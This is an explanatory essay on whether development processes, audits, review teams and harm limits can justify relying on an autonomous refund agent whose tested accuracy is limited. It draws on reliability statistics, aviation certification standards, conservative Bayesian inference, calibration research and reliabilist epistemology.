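# Can process controls justify relying on autonomous AI when evidence of accuracy is limited?

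## The question and the terms it needs

An autonomous AI system, often called an agent, carries out actions without a person deciding each one. Businesses and public bodies use agents to answer customers, change records and move money, and they often have to decide whether to let an agent act before they have enough results to know how often it goes wrong. They usually do have process controls, which are the steps an organisation takes to make, check, limit and take responsibility for a system, as distinct from the system's measured results. Engineers, philosophers, auditors and psychologists disagree about how far those controls can justify relying on an agent when there are few results.

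Suppose an online retailer wants an agent to decide refund claims without prior human approval. The agent checks the customer's message, any photographs and the order record, then pays or refuses. The company has tested the agent on 300 cases and found no errors. It also has a documented development process, a review team and an audit certificate. Similar products already exist. *Amazon Connect introduces agentic self-service* (2025), an announcement from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, described an agent that looks up a caller's order and processes a refund, with a human representative able to take over at any point. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) covered an extension of the same product range.

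The retailer's four items are evidence of different things. The 300 cases are evidence that this version of the agent, on claims like those, agreed with whoever worked out the right answers. They are evidence against an error rate much above one in a hundred, but they do not rule out lower rates. The development records are evidence that people took certain steps, but whether those steps make wrong refunds rarer needs separate support. The review team might reduce the number of errors that go uncorrected, depending on when it looks and what it finds.

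The certificate is harder to interpret. An audit is an outside party's verification of an organisation's claims and practices, with access to non-public information, so the certificate's meaning depends on which claims the auditor verified. The auditor may have re-run the 300 cases or may only have confirmed that a folder of policies exists.

### Why demonstrated accuracy is often limited

Demonstrated accuracy is measured performance, on tests or in use, under conditions like those in which people will rely on the system. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, a stated operating envelope (the users, inputs and tools the claim covers) and documented evidence. For the retailer, failure includes paying a false claim, refusing a genuine one and paying the wrong amount. It should also include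 using another customer's private data to reach the right refund, since Pan and colleagues count unacceptable processes as failures, as well as wrong outcomes.

Accuracy is also only one part of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. One set simulates customer service, with agents issuing refunds and changing bookings. The researchers ran each task five times and found that agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs. Wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation across all the models. If the retailer ran each of its 300 claims only once, it does not know whether the agent would give the same answer if it handled a claim again.

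Test cases are few partly because someone competent has to establish the right answer to each. The errors that matter most may also be the rarest. Pan and colleagues describe the severity of agent failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most are harmless and a few are catastrophic, and they warn that random testing may seldom meet the conditions that carry most of the risk. Their simple measure of risk is the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. In an invented example, one agent overpays by £20 on one claim in a hundred, losing an average of 20p a claim. Another pays out £5,000 by mistake on one claim in ten thousand, losing an average of 50p a claim. The second agent would very probably get through 300 tests without an error, even though it loses more on average.

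Conditions also change, and in refund work they change because some customers try to get money they are not owed. Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge* (2026) reported on shoppers who send in AI-generated photographs of damage, such as torn sheets or spilled make-up. Jordan Shamir, who runs the fraud-prevention platform Yofi, told the outlet that such cases had gone from occasional to daily across Yofi's merchants. Test claims from a few years ago would include no such photographs. More generally, *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance.

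The agent itself also changes often. When a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow changes, Pan and colleagues want the organisation to document the change and retest whatever it affects, because evidence from the old configuration may no longer hold. If a supplier replaces the underlying model every few months, a company's test results could go out of date about as fast as it gathers them.

Some outcomes become known late or not at all. Scott Tannen, chief executive of the bedding company Boll & Branch, admitted to Modern Retail that among the faked claims "there's probably some that got through that we didn't realize". Customers whom the agent wrongly refuses may complain, but those it wrongly pays will not. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the term "selective labels" for the general problem that earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone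 can observe. A lender, for example, learns who repays only among the applicants it approved, and researchers have found that testing a credit algorithm on those applicants misrepresents its accuracy for everyone who applies. The retailer's complaints file similarly leaves out customers who were wrongly paid, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that the agent makes few errors.

### What process controls do

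"Process" covers many activities, which relate to accuracy in different ways or not at all. Sorting them by what they do makes these differences easier to see.

| What the control does | Example in the refund case | What it could support, if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes development | A second engineer checks every change to the refund rules | The belief that the agent makes fewer errors |
| Produces performance evidence | The company re-runs its test claims after each model update | Demonstrated accuracy itself |
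| Catches errors before harm | A separate program compares each refund with the order before money leaves | The belief that fewer errors reach customers or the accounts |
| Limits the harm of an error | The agent cannot pay more than £50, and the company can reverse payments | The belief that each error costs less |
| Assigns responsibility | A named manager answers for wrong decisions and customers can appeal | An expectation that someone will put errors right and has a reason to prevent them |

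The £50 cap lowers the accuracy the company needs from the agent without changing how accurate the agent is. Arguments about "safeguards" easily go wrong when people treat a smaller loss as a lower error rate.

One control can do several of these jobs. If the review team sees claims before the company pays them, it catches errors before they cause harm. If it samples last week's decisions, it produces evidence of performance, and it also limits harm where the company can recover a payment. If it approves four hundred claims an hour without opening the photographs, it does none of these jobs, even though the organisation chart looks the same in all three cases.

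A control of that last kind only signals diligence. A rough test is whether a careless company could display the control as easily as a careful one. Anyone can copy a policy document, but a dated log of the errors that reviewers caught, with the amounts, is harder to produce and gives an outsider something to check. Pan and colleagues argue that controls support a reliability claim only when records show how the system operated and whether each control worked. Their suggested measures include the proportion of unsafe actions that a control intercepts before any external effect, and the time the organisation needs to detect and contain a failure.

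### Reliance, trust and who is relying on what

Relying on something means acting on the expectation that it will perform as needed. On most philosophical accounts, trust is reliance plus something more, such as an expectation of goodwill or commitment whose violation counts as betrayal.

When people talk about "trust in AI", they tend to ignore that difference. They also tend to confuse whether people do rely on a system, whether they should, and whom or what they are relying on. David Tate, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the US government, shows how the first two can differ in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (2021). He recalls that when American Airlines returned the Boeing 737 Max to service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Passengers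 might reasonably have found that reassuring, but it was of no use to regulators.

Tate calls a system "assured" only when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. For day-to-day users, the aim is appropriate reliance, which depends on training and interface design as well as test results. In the refund case, claims staff may come to rely on the agent or ignore it. Whether the finance director should let it pay out money is a separate question, which a survey of staff satisfaction would not settle. The finance director needs warranted reliance, meaning reliance supported by good evidence, whether or not the person feels confident.

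Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022), in *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, found three objects of reliance in the literature they reviewed: the technology, the organisation that develops or deploys it, and wider structures such as laws and sanctions. They also separate the people who use an AI system from those it merely affects and from those who build, buy or regulate it. A customer waiting for a refund, who is in the affected group, relies on the retailer and perhaps on consumer law, and may not know that an agent exists. The retailer's 300 cases are evidence about the agent, while its development records are mostly evidence about the organisation. Anyone who bases confidence in the agent on confidence in the company needs an argument for doing so.

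### Two senses of calibration

The word "calibration" has two meanings in this literature, and both turn up in discussions of when to rely on AI.

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that if a well-calibrated model forecasts an 80% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 80% of them. A model that gives 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time is overconfident.

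Calibrated reliance means that a person or organisation relies on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, describes the aim as reliance that tracks the system's actual capability under the conditions users encounter, so simply raising or lowering users' average trust would not achieve it.

People can misjudge how far to rely on a model even when its probabilities are well calibrated. Nizri and colleagues gave 150 people forecasts from five versions of a rain-prediction system. They asked participants how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity and how much they trusted the model. Recalibrating the model cut its average calibration error from about 9 percentage points to under 1. Participants' trust ratings showed no apparent difference. Their decisions followed the predictions significantly more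 closely only when the researchers also adjusted the displayed numbers for the way people misjudge probabilities.

Even a calibrated model may not help anyone decide when to rely on it. If the refund agent reports 95% confidence on every claim and is right on 95% of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone find the 5% it gets wrong. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates successes from failures. In their tests, calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination had improved only on the customer-service tasks and not on the general-assistant ones.

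Calibrated reliance also assumes that someone can establish what the right answer was. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers apply the idea to decisions where nobody can, because the goals or possible outcomes are unclear. This objection mostly doesn't apply to refund claims, since there is a fact about whether an item arrived torn. It applies more to a goodwill refund for a loyal customer who missed the deadline. Once the agent acts alone, no employee decides whether to accept its answer on each claim, so the company can calibrate its reliance only by choosing which kinds of claim to hand over.

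### The positions in dispute

The main views about the refund company's problem are these:

- Some engineers hold that sound development raises prior confidence, the probability an assessor gives to a reliability claim before counting operating results, so that a modest run of clean tests goes further.
- Some philosophers hold that people can be justified in relying on a system they cannot see into if they have enough reliability indicators, meaning methods, metrics, skills or practices that count as evidence that it is reliable.
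- Others answer that only demonstrated accuracy counts, because careful people also build things that do not work.
- Advocates of audit hold that independent checks on an organisation can give outsiders grounds for reliance that the organisation's own assurances cannot.
- Critics who study human behaviour point to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without adequate checking or to miss what the automation failed to flag, and argue that visible safeguards can push reliance beyond what the system's accuracy warrants.
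- A more practical view is that with good enough oversight and tight enough limits on harm, a company can use an agent whose accuracy it knows only roughly.
- On a further view, even an agent that met every one of these demands would have earned reliance and not trust.

Accuracy matters on all of these views, and the retailer has some evidence of it from its 300 cases. The dispute is over what process evidence contributes alongside them. It might add to them, so that clean tests and good practice together provide more support than clean tests alone. It might stand in for tests the company cannot run, such as tests on frauds that nobody has tried yet. Or it might serve only as a report of accuracy, like an auditor's signature under a set of test results. In that case, a certificate with no measurements behind it is worth nothing to the finance director, and the audit fee would have been better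 spent on more test claims.

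## The engineering case for counting process as evidence

Engineers who count process as evidence usually begin with how little a clean test run can prove. Suppose an agent decides a fraction p of claims wrongly, and an error on one claim makes an error on the next neither more nor less likely. The chance that it gets through n claims without an error is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that a clean run leaves plausible, a statistician sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

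p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After n cases without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is close to 3/n for any reasonably large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For the retailer's 300 clean cases, the bound is 0.99%. An agent with a higher error rate would have less than a one in twenty chance of completing 300 cases without an error.

Ruling out lower error rates takes many more cases. The retailer would need about 3,000 error-free cases to support a rate below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 for 1 in 10,000, and someone would have to establish the right answer to every one. The same arithmetic appears in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce its table of how many failure-free demands a system needs at 95% confidence. The table lists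 300 for the lowest of the standard's four safety integrity levels and 300,000 for the highest.

### Why aviation relies on process

Where a failure of airliner software could contribute to a catastrophe, the target is one failure in a billion flying hours, which no feasible test could confirm. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) write in *Software safety* that statistical testing before release can generally show failure rates of between one in 1,000 hours and one in 10,000. They cite Butler and Finelli's estimate that testing to the billion-hour target would take 114,155 years, which is a billion hours on one machine. The 3/n rule would triple that, so a thousand copies running at once would still need more than three centuries. Daniels and Tudor point out that running a million copies for an hour each gives no assurance about the second hour.

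DO-178C, the aviation industry's standard for airborne software, sets objectives for the development process instead of a failure rate that the software must be shown to meet. Level A, for the most critical software, has 71 objectives, Level B has 69, Level C has 62 and Level D has 26. *AMC 20-115D*, guidance from the European regulator EASA, describes the processes the objectives cover, from planning and development through verification to quality assurance. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017), its American counterpart, tells applicants to satisfy every objective for the level and to produce the records that show it.

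DO-178C also says that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". Regulators therefore accept software for roles where the chance of failure must be below one in a billion, on evidence that includes no failure rate. The standard leaves the justification mostly implicit, so a later report published by the FAA set it out as an explicit assurance case.

### The same tests on two products

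One reason to count process as evidence is that the 3/n bound ignores who wrote the software, which any sensible buyer would consider. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously assessing software reliability and safety*, observed that two programs with the same number of successful tests get the same bound, even if the best developers on the market wrote one and unskilled amateurs wrote the other.

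They illustrated the difference with invented but plausible numbers. A customer requires no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. Judging by the past products of a mediocre development process, a new program from it has a 21% chance of missing this requirement. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the chance falls to 5%. With a better process, the chance is 5% before any testing and 1% after the same tests. In this example, switching to the better process reduces the risk about as much as running 10,000 failure-free tests on a program from the mediocre one.

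The calculation behind these figures is Bayesian. An assessor starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called the prior, and then updates it with the test results. The prior reflects everything known before testing, including process evidence. It hardly matters when the test evidence is overwhelming, but it can decide the result when tests are few compared with the reliability required, as they are for the retailer and the aircraft manufacturer.

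### The probability that software has no faults

Strigini and Fenton's example does not explain why examining documents and code should provide evidence of how often a program fails. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) proposed an explanation for aviation in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*. Assurance of this kind is a search for faults, or defects in the software, whereas failures happen only when the software runs. Nobody expects the final assurance to find faults in critical software, and finding some would cast doubt on all the earlier work. Rushby and his colleagues suggest that the purpose of the final assurance is to raise confidence that the software contains no faults that could cause a failure of the relevant severity. They write the probability that this is true as p_nf, for "non-faulty".

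Fault-freeness is an odd thing to aim for, since a program with a few very rare faults might do just as well in practice. Its advantage is mathematical. Software with no faults never fails, however long it runs. If p is the failure rate per demand in the case where the software does have faults, the chance of surviving n independent demands is

p_nf + (1 − p_nf)(1 − p)^n

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first does not depend on n. If p_nf = 0.9, p = 0.001 and n = 10,000, the chance that faulty software survives all 10,000 demands is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005, so the total probability of survival is about 0.90. If p_nf were 0, the total would be about 0.00005. Almost all of the confidence in long-run survival therefore comes from the probability that the software has no faults.

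Clean operation then raises p_nf, because faulty software is less likely to produce it. After 1,000 clean runs, Bayes' theorem gives

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.999^1,000) = 0.9 / 0.937 ≈ 0.96

By itself, a run of 1,000 demands without a failure supports only a failure rate below about 3 in 1,000. Combined with the process evidence, it supports 96% confidence that the software will never fail in the relevant way. This is the strongest form of the engineering case, and it shows that process evidence and test results can support more together than either could alone.

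The improvement from 0.90 to 0.96 depends on the assumption that faulty software fails once in 1,000 demands. If it failed once in 100,000, the same 1,000 clean runs would raise p_nf only to 0.901, because faulty software would nearly always survive them too. Since nobody knows the failure rate of undiscovered faults, Rushby and colleagues use the worst-case rate, which gives the lowest chance of surviving the next period given the clean record so far.

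### Bootstrapping

Even with that method, there are too few test flights to justify confidence over the whole life of an aircraft type. Rushby and colleagues estimate that a type makes 100 million to a billion flights in its lifetime, compared with perhaps 1,000 test flights before certification. That many test flights add almost nothing to the 90% floor.

They answer that on the first day a regulator needs confidence only in, say, the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying, rather than in the whole lifetime. If those months pass without failure, the longer record can support the next six months with a larger fleet. They call this "bootstrapping". With p_nf at 0.9, the worst-case chance of no failure is about 97% for a stage as long as all the failure-free operation so far, and about 93% for a stage nine times as long. The longer the next stage is compared with the record,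 the closer the chance falls to 90%.

Staging also limits the harm if the original assessment was wrong. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) imagined that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most one in ten million flights, and that the other 10% are much worse, at one in a hundred. Someone who boards a new model knowing nothing else about it faces a risk of up to about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the bad models. Making the good models ten times safer would not noticeably change that risk, but halving the proportion of bad ones would halve it. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where thorough assessments before operation were badly wrong, and argues that risk estimates should explicitly include the chance of such mistakes.

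*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) turns staged deployment into a method for rolling out a new type of system while keeping the expected harm acceptable as evidence accumulates. The retailer could do something similar by letting the agent decide 300 live claims, then 600, then 1,200. It would have to check those decisions properly, because unnoticed wrong payments would otherwise count as correct decisions.

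### Agents that will sometimes fail

The fault-freeness theory suits a short control program with an exact specification, but not a refund agent built on a language model. Tests by Rabanser and colleagues showed that such agents fail, so an honest assessor would put the probability that one of them has no faults at close to zero before testing it.

Software without faults cannot fail, so one relevant failure reduces p_nf to zero, however good the development process was. The first term of the formula then disappears, and the chance of handling another 10,000 claims without an error, at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, is about 0.00005.

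It can still be reasonable to claim that the conventional software around the model is free of faults. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about autonomous vehicles, which often have separate, fairly simple subsystems that can bring the car to a safe stop. The retailer's £50 payment cap might be a few lines of ordinary code. An assessor could be very confident that those lines are correct while still doubting the agent.

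### Conservative Bayesian inference

For the agent itself, engineers replace the claim of "no faults" with "a failure rate below some small number". This lets them count process evidence without assuming that the system is perfect. The change also brings back the problem of the prior, because there are infinitely many possible failure rates, and an assessor who writes down a complete distribution over them must make up most of it. Zhao and colleagues warn that when the data contain few or no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on the made-up parts.

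Conservative Bayesian inference requires less of an assessor, who states only what the evidence can support, such as "80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000". Many distributions fit this statement. The method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim the assessor wants to make, and reports the resulting confidence in that claim. Anyone who accepts the 80% and the assumptions about how failures occur should be at least that confident.

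Suppose the retailer wants to claim that the agent's error rate is below 1 in 200. When there have been no errors, the worst prior has a simple form. It places the favourable 80% on a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, which is as bad as the stated belief permits. It places the remaining 20% on a rate just above 1 in 200. A much worse agent would probably have made an error by now, so the hardest possibility to exclude is an agent that only narrowly misses the requirement. Write θ for the prior confidence, ε for the rate it refers to and b for the bound to be claimed. After n clean trials, the guaranteed confidence is

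θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

The retailer's 300 clean cases bring this probability to 93%, and 389 would bring it to 95%. The classical calculation at the start of the section, which uses no prior, requires 598 clean cases for 95% confidence in the same bound. Zhao and colleagues note that the two 95% figures mean different things. The classical figure means that an agent worse than the bound would pass all 598 tests at most 5% of the time. The Bayesian figure is the probability that the agent meets the bound, given the prior belief and the test results. A finance director probably wants to know the Bayesian figure, although it requires more assumptions.

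Zhao and colleagues applied the method to autonomous vehicles and compared their results with a widely cited RAND Corporation study. They evaluated the claim that a vehicle is as safe as human drivers, who had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in the American data used. Their prior belief was that the developers had met a goal a hundred times stricter. The table compares their results with the refund example at the same levels of prior confidence.

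| Prior confidence that the developers met their goal | Clean refund claims needed for "below 1 in 200" (goal: 1 in 1,000) | Fatality-free miles needed for "as safe as human drivers" (goal: 100 times safer) |
|---|---|---|
| No prior used (classical method) | 598 | 275 million |
| 90% | 187 | 69 million |
| 10% | 1,282 | 476 million |

In the vehicle case, strong prior confidence cuts testing by about three-quarters, but weak prior confidence requires more testing than ignoring the prior. A process therefore saves tests only if it leaves the assessor's confidence above the break-even point. That point is just under 50% for the vehicles and about 63% for the refund agent, whose goal is closer to the bound that the retailer wants to claim.

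Such a belief also limits what testing can show. Zhao and colleagues show that no number of miles without a failure will support a failure rate lower than the one in the prior statement. If the retailer's evidence concerns only whether the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the retailer cannot use this method to conclude that it is below 1 in 10,000, even after a million claims without a failure. The retailer would need another belief about the lower rate, with its own justification.

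### The cost of one error

One error no longer destroys all confidence, but it still reduces it substantially because it changes the worst prior. A sceptic can now argue that the good agents are so reliable that they would almost never make this error, so the error suggests that this agent is one of the bad ones. If the prior allows a failure rate of exactly zero, this argument reduces confidence to zero, as it did for p_nf.

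Zhao and colleagues prevent this by adding a floor, the lowest credible failure rate. For cars they use one in 10^15 miles, since tyres and engines can fail even if the software is perfect. The choice of floor greatly affects how much evidence is needed after an error. Suppose the retailer sets it at 1 in 10,000, keeps the 80% belief and finds one error. It then needs about 1,100 claims in total, all the others clean, to be 95% confident in a rate below 1 in 200, compared with 389 with no error. With a floor of one in a million, it needs about 2,000. An assessor who accepts from the start that the agent will sometimes get things wrong can therefore recover from an error sooner than one who leaves open that it might be nearly perfect.

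The vehicle figures show the same sensitivity. For a bound somewhat stricter than the human rate, one fatality raises the requirement to 3.9 billion miles with 90% prior confidence, compared with 1.15 billion in a Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand. Strong prior confidence, which reduced the required mileage when there were no fatalities, increases it after one.

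The type of error can matter too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that can fail by intervening when it shouldn't or by not intervening when it should. Many operating logs would record only that it failed. This missing detail doesn't affect the assessment until a failure occurs. After one failure, an analysis that ignores the type of failure may find that a feasible amount of further failure-free operation would restore confidence, while one that includes it may find that a thousand times as much is needed, or that no amount would be enough.

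The prior again explains this result. If the floor applies only to the total failure rate, a good monitor could be one that almost never fails in one of the two ways, so a failure of that type is almost conclusive evidence that the monitor is not good. Setting a separate floor for each type makes recovery possible, though still much slower than the coarse analysis suggests. The retailer should therefore record whether each error was a wrongful payment or a wrongful refusal. An analysis that lumps them together can be too optimistic, even though its method has "conservative" in the name, because the guarantee holds only for the data and model used.

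### When the agent or its work changes

The retailer's 300 cases may be weaker evidence after the supplier replaces the underlying model. Zhao and colleagues considered a vehicle with 69 million fatality-free miles that moves to a new city or receives a new software version. An assessor who was certain that the new situation was no more dangerous could transfer the whole record. An assessor who was 99% confident of this would require about 19 million new miles, and one who was 80% confident would require about 170 million, more than the original vehicle needed. The requirement can exceed the original one because the first assessment began with 90% confidence that the developers had met a very strict goal, whereas after the change the assessor has only the weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

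Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, let the assessor hold a belief about the goal in the new conditions as well. Their example is a vehicle that has operated through the winter and continues into the summer, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In the worst case, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off, so adding more winter driving does not keep raising confidence. The vehicle stays the same in their example, and they leave software updates to future work. For a refund agent with a new model inside, eight cases handled by the old model would probably replace less than one handled by the new model.

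All of these calculations also assume that trials are independent and conditions are stable, and Daniels and Tudor think that software rarely behaves this way. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failure and then fail the next day. By the 3/n rule, those failure-free hours would support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 hours. They conclude that models which assume a constant chance of failure create too much confidence in testing and service history.

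The analysis can include doubt about whether tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that an assessor with too little confidence beforehand should not bother testing, because a long clean run will eventually lower confidence. Such a run is also what one would expect from a mediocre system in an easy stretch of conditions. If the retailer's 300 test claims all came from one quiet month, the company has learned less than it would have from 300 independent tests. Salako and Muhammad found that doubt about independence weakens the evidence less when the assessor is nearly sure the tests are independent and starts with high confidence in the system.

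### Where the prior comes from

The calculations so far have assumed the 80% or 90% figure. Critics of process evidence object that nobody knows how to get from a development process to such a number. Habli and colleagues call this the "inductive gap". Good tools, techniques and methods do not necessarily produce the required failure rate, and whether they usually do in the field is disputed. A standard can require more rigorous work for more critical software, but how much rigour it assigns to each level is a matter of judgement.

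Habli and colleagues still think process evidence is useful, because a sound process gives some assurance that its outputs, such as test results and mathematical proofs, are trustworthy. But an argument from those outputs to the product's behaviour is missing. They want developers to write one, starting from what the software must do and showing how each piece of evidence bears on it. The retailer's claim that "a second engineer checks every change" becomes relevant to accuracy if the company can say which errors the check targets and how many of them it catches.

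Bloomfield and Guerra, in *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments*, try to quantify that argument by treating development as a series of barriers. Each phase creates faults at some rate, and each review or test catches some proportion of the faults that reach it. If a project creates 100 faults, and a review, tests and an automated analysis in turn catch 50%, 60% and 75% of the faults that reach them, then 100 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 5 faults remain. The full model does this separately for faults in the requirements, the design and the code, and uses ranges instead of single values.

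An earlier theory connects the number of remaining faults, N, to a failure rate. A fault that causes failures at a rate λ has a chance of e^(−λT) of staying hidden through T hours of operation. If developers fix each fault when it first causes a failure, the fault's expected contribution to the failure rate after T hours is λe^(−λT). This is at most 1/(eT), because faults that cause frequent failures have usually been fixed by then, and faults that cause rare failures add little to the rate. The expected failure rate from N faults is therefore at most N/(eT). For four remaining faults and 10,000 hours of operation, the bound is about one failure in 6,800 hours.

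Bloomfield and Guerra tried the barrier model on two projects at a company that makes safety-critical systems. Because the developers had departed from the official plan, Bloomfield and Guerra reconstructed the actual process from dated documents and fault reports. Using rates from one project, the model predicted about four remaining faults in the other, with a 50% chance that the true number was between two and seven. Users of the software had found five.

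This answers the claim that process can never yield a number, but it is a single successful prediction, covering about 2,500 new lines of code, and Bloomfield and Guerra had doubts about the data for that project. They also note that the method can mislead if a difficult project both creates more faults and weakens the reviews, or if a takeover or time pressure changes how a company works. The rates varied widely even between two rounds of the same project. The method also requires an organisation to keep good records of its own mistakes.

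It is harder still to apply to a language model. A reviewer can find, count and remove separate faults in ordinary code, but a trained model has no comparable list of faults. A company can still measure some of the numbers. It can plant errors and count how many a check catches. Daniels and Tudor describe a 2018 trial at Warwick University in which human review and two software tools, one of them from Tudor's own company, each found all 48 errors planted in some automotive designs. The retailer could plant false claims in the review team's queue in the same way. This would measure how well the team catches errors, but not how many the agent makes.

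The remaining evidence is the track record of similar systems. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the proportion of comparable systems, verified in comparable ways, that turned out to be as good as their developers believed, and then allowing for doubts about the data. Salako and Muhammad recommend using formal methods to elicit probabilities from experts, as in American nuclear risk studies, and testing how much the conclusion changes with a different but equally defensible prior.

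Suppose the retailer's supplier has put ten earlier agents through the same process, and eight turned out to have error rates below 1 in 1,000. That suggests a prior of 80% that the new agent's rate is also that low, but with only ten agents, a 95% confidence interval for the true proportion runs from about 44% to 97%. The retailer could claim a rate below 1 in 200 without testing the new agent if the prior were 97%, but it would need nearly 800 error-free cases if the prior were 44%, about 200 more than if it had ignored the supplier's process.

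## The philosophical case: outside signs of reliability as justification

The engineers' calculations start from a probability that someone has to supply. Some philosophers start instead from the theory of justified belief and ask when a person may accept a system's answer without being able to follow how the system reached it. Many build on process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman introduced in 1979. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, this theory holds that whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the processes that caused it. A process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs.

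Suppose two claims clerks look at the same photograph of a torn sheet and both correctly conclude that the photograph is fake. One has seen thousands of such photographs and is nearly always right about them. The other is suspicious because the customer writes in capital letters. Process reliabilism counts only the experienced clerk's belief as justified, even if she can't say what gave the photograph away. Philosophers call such theories externalist because what justifies a belief can be something the believer can't explain. That makes them attractive for AI systems, which often no one can explain.

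### Computational reliabilism

One common response to an unexplainable system is to make it transparent. A tool called LIME, for example, estimates which inputs mattered to a prediction. If a system predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might show that sneezing and headache counted for the prediction and a lack of fatigue counted against it. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) object that this explanation comes from a second algorithm, so the doctor still needs a reason to believe that the second algorithm represents the first correctly. Durán and Jongsma do accept transparency as one sign of reliability among others.

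The alternative is computational reliabilism, which *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) defines as the view that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm is one whose outputs are true most of the time. People make an algorithm reliable by using reliability indicators to specify, code and maintain it. Someone can check these indicators without seeing inside the algorithm, and Durán sorts them into three types.

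*Technical performance* covers how well people build, test and maintain the algorithm. Developers of a system that predicts how a disease will progress can compare its predictions with the records of earlier patients. Technical performance also covers signs of unreliability. The radiotherapy machine Therac-25, which gave patients overdoses, had inadequately tested software, cryptic error messages and no backup safety mechanism.

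*Computer-based scientific practice* concerns whether the algorithm incorporates sound knowledge of its subject. The drug-discovery system BenevolentAI used a graph of known relations between diseases, genes and drugs to propose baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Durán imagines a version that reached the same proposal from patterns in data alone, and argues that researchers should not believe its proposal until they have connected it with existing knowledge and run clinical trials.

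*Social construction of reliability* covers debate, replication, and acceptance or rejection by the people concerned. After the baricitinib proposal appeared, other doctors warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against other viruses. The researchers behind the proposal largely agreed, and the exchange clarified which patients the drug suited.

This third heading comes closest to an ordinary company's controls. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) lists under it staff training, incident reporting, monitoring after deployment, audits, clear responsibility and rules for managing updates. The refund company has several of these, so the theory appears to justify the company's belief in its agent.

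### A face classifier that scored 0.95

Durán uses a notorious case to argue that a high score is not enough. In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang (2016) defended their study, in which they trained four classifiers to separate "criminals" from "non-criminals" by their faces. They used 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men, 730 of whom they labelled as criminals. Their best classifier, a neural network, scored 0.9540.

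Durán takes this to mean that the network classified about 95% of faces correctly, but the original paper reports 0.9540 as the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This means that if someone picks one photograph at random from each group, the network gives the criminal's photograph the higher score about 95% of the time. The network labelled 89.51% of the photographs correctly. Labelling every man "non-criminal" would have been correct for 61%, since 1,126 of the 1,856 men were in that group.

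Neither figure gives the chance that a man whom the network flags is a criminal. Wu and Zhang worked this out in their reply to critics. They assumed that the network flags 89% of criminals and 7% of other men, and that 0.36% of men are criminals:

(0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 0.044

On these assumptions, more than 95 of every 100 men flagged would not be criminals. The true share is probably even higher, because the network may have learned nothing about criminals. The criminals' photographs came from police departments, and the others came from the internet, mostly from the websites of employers and similar organisations. *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) points out that any consistent difference between the two sources would match the labels perfectly, and the network would use it.

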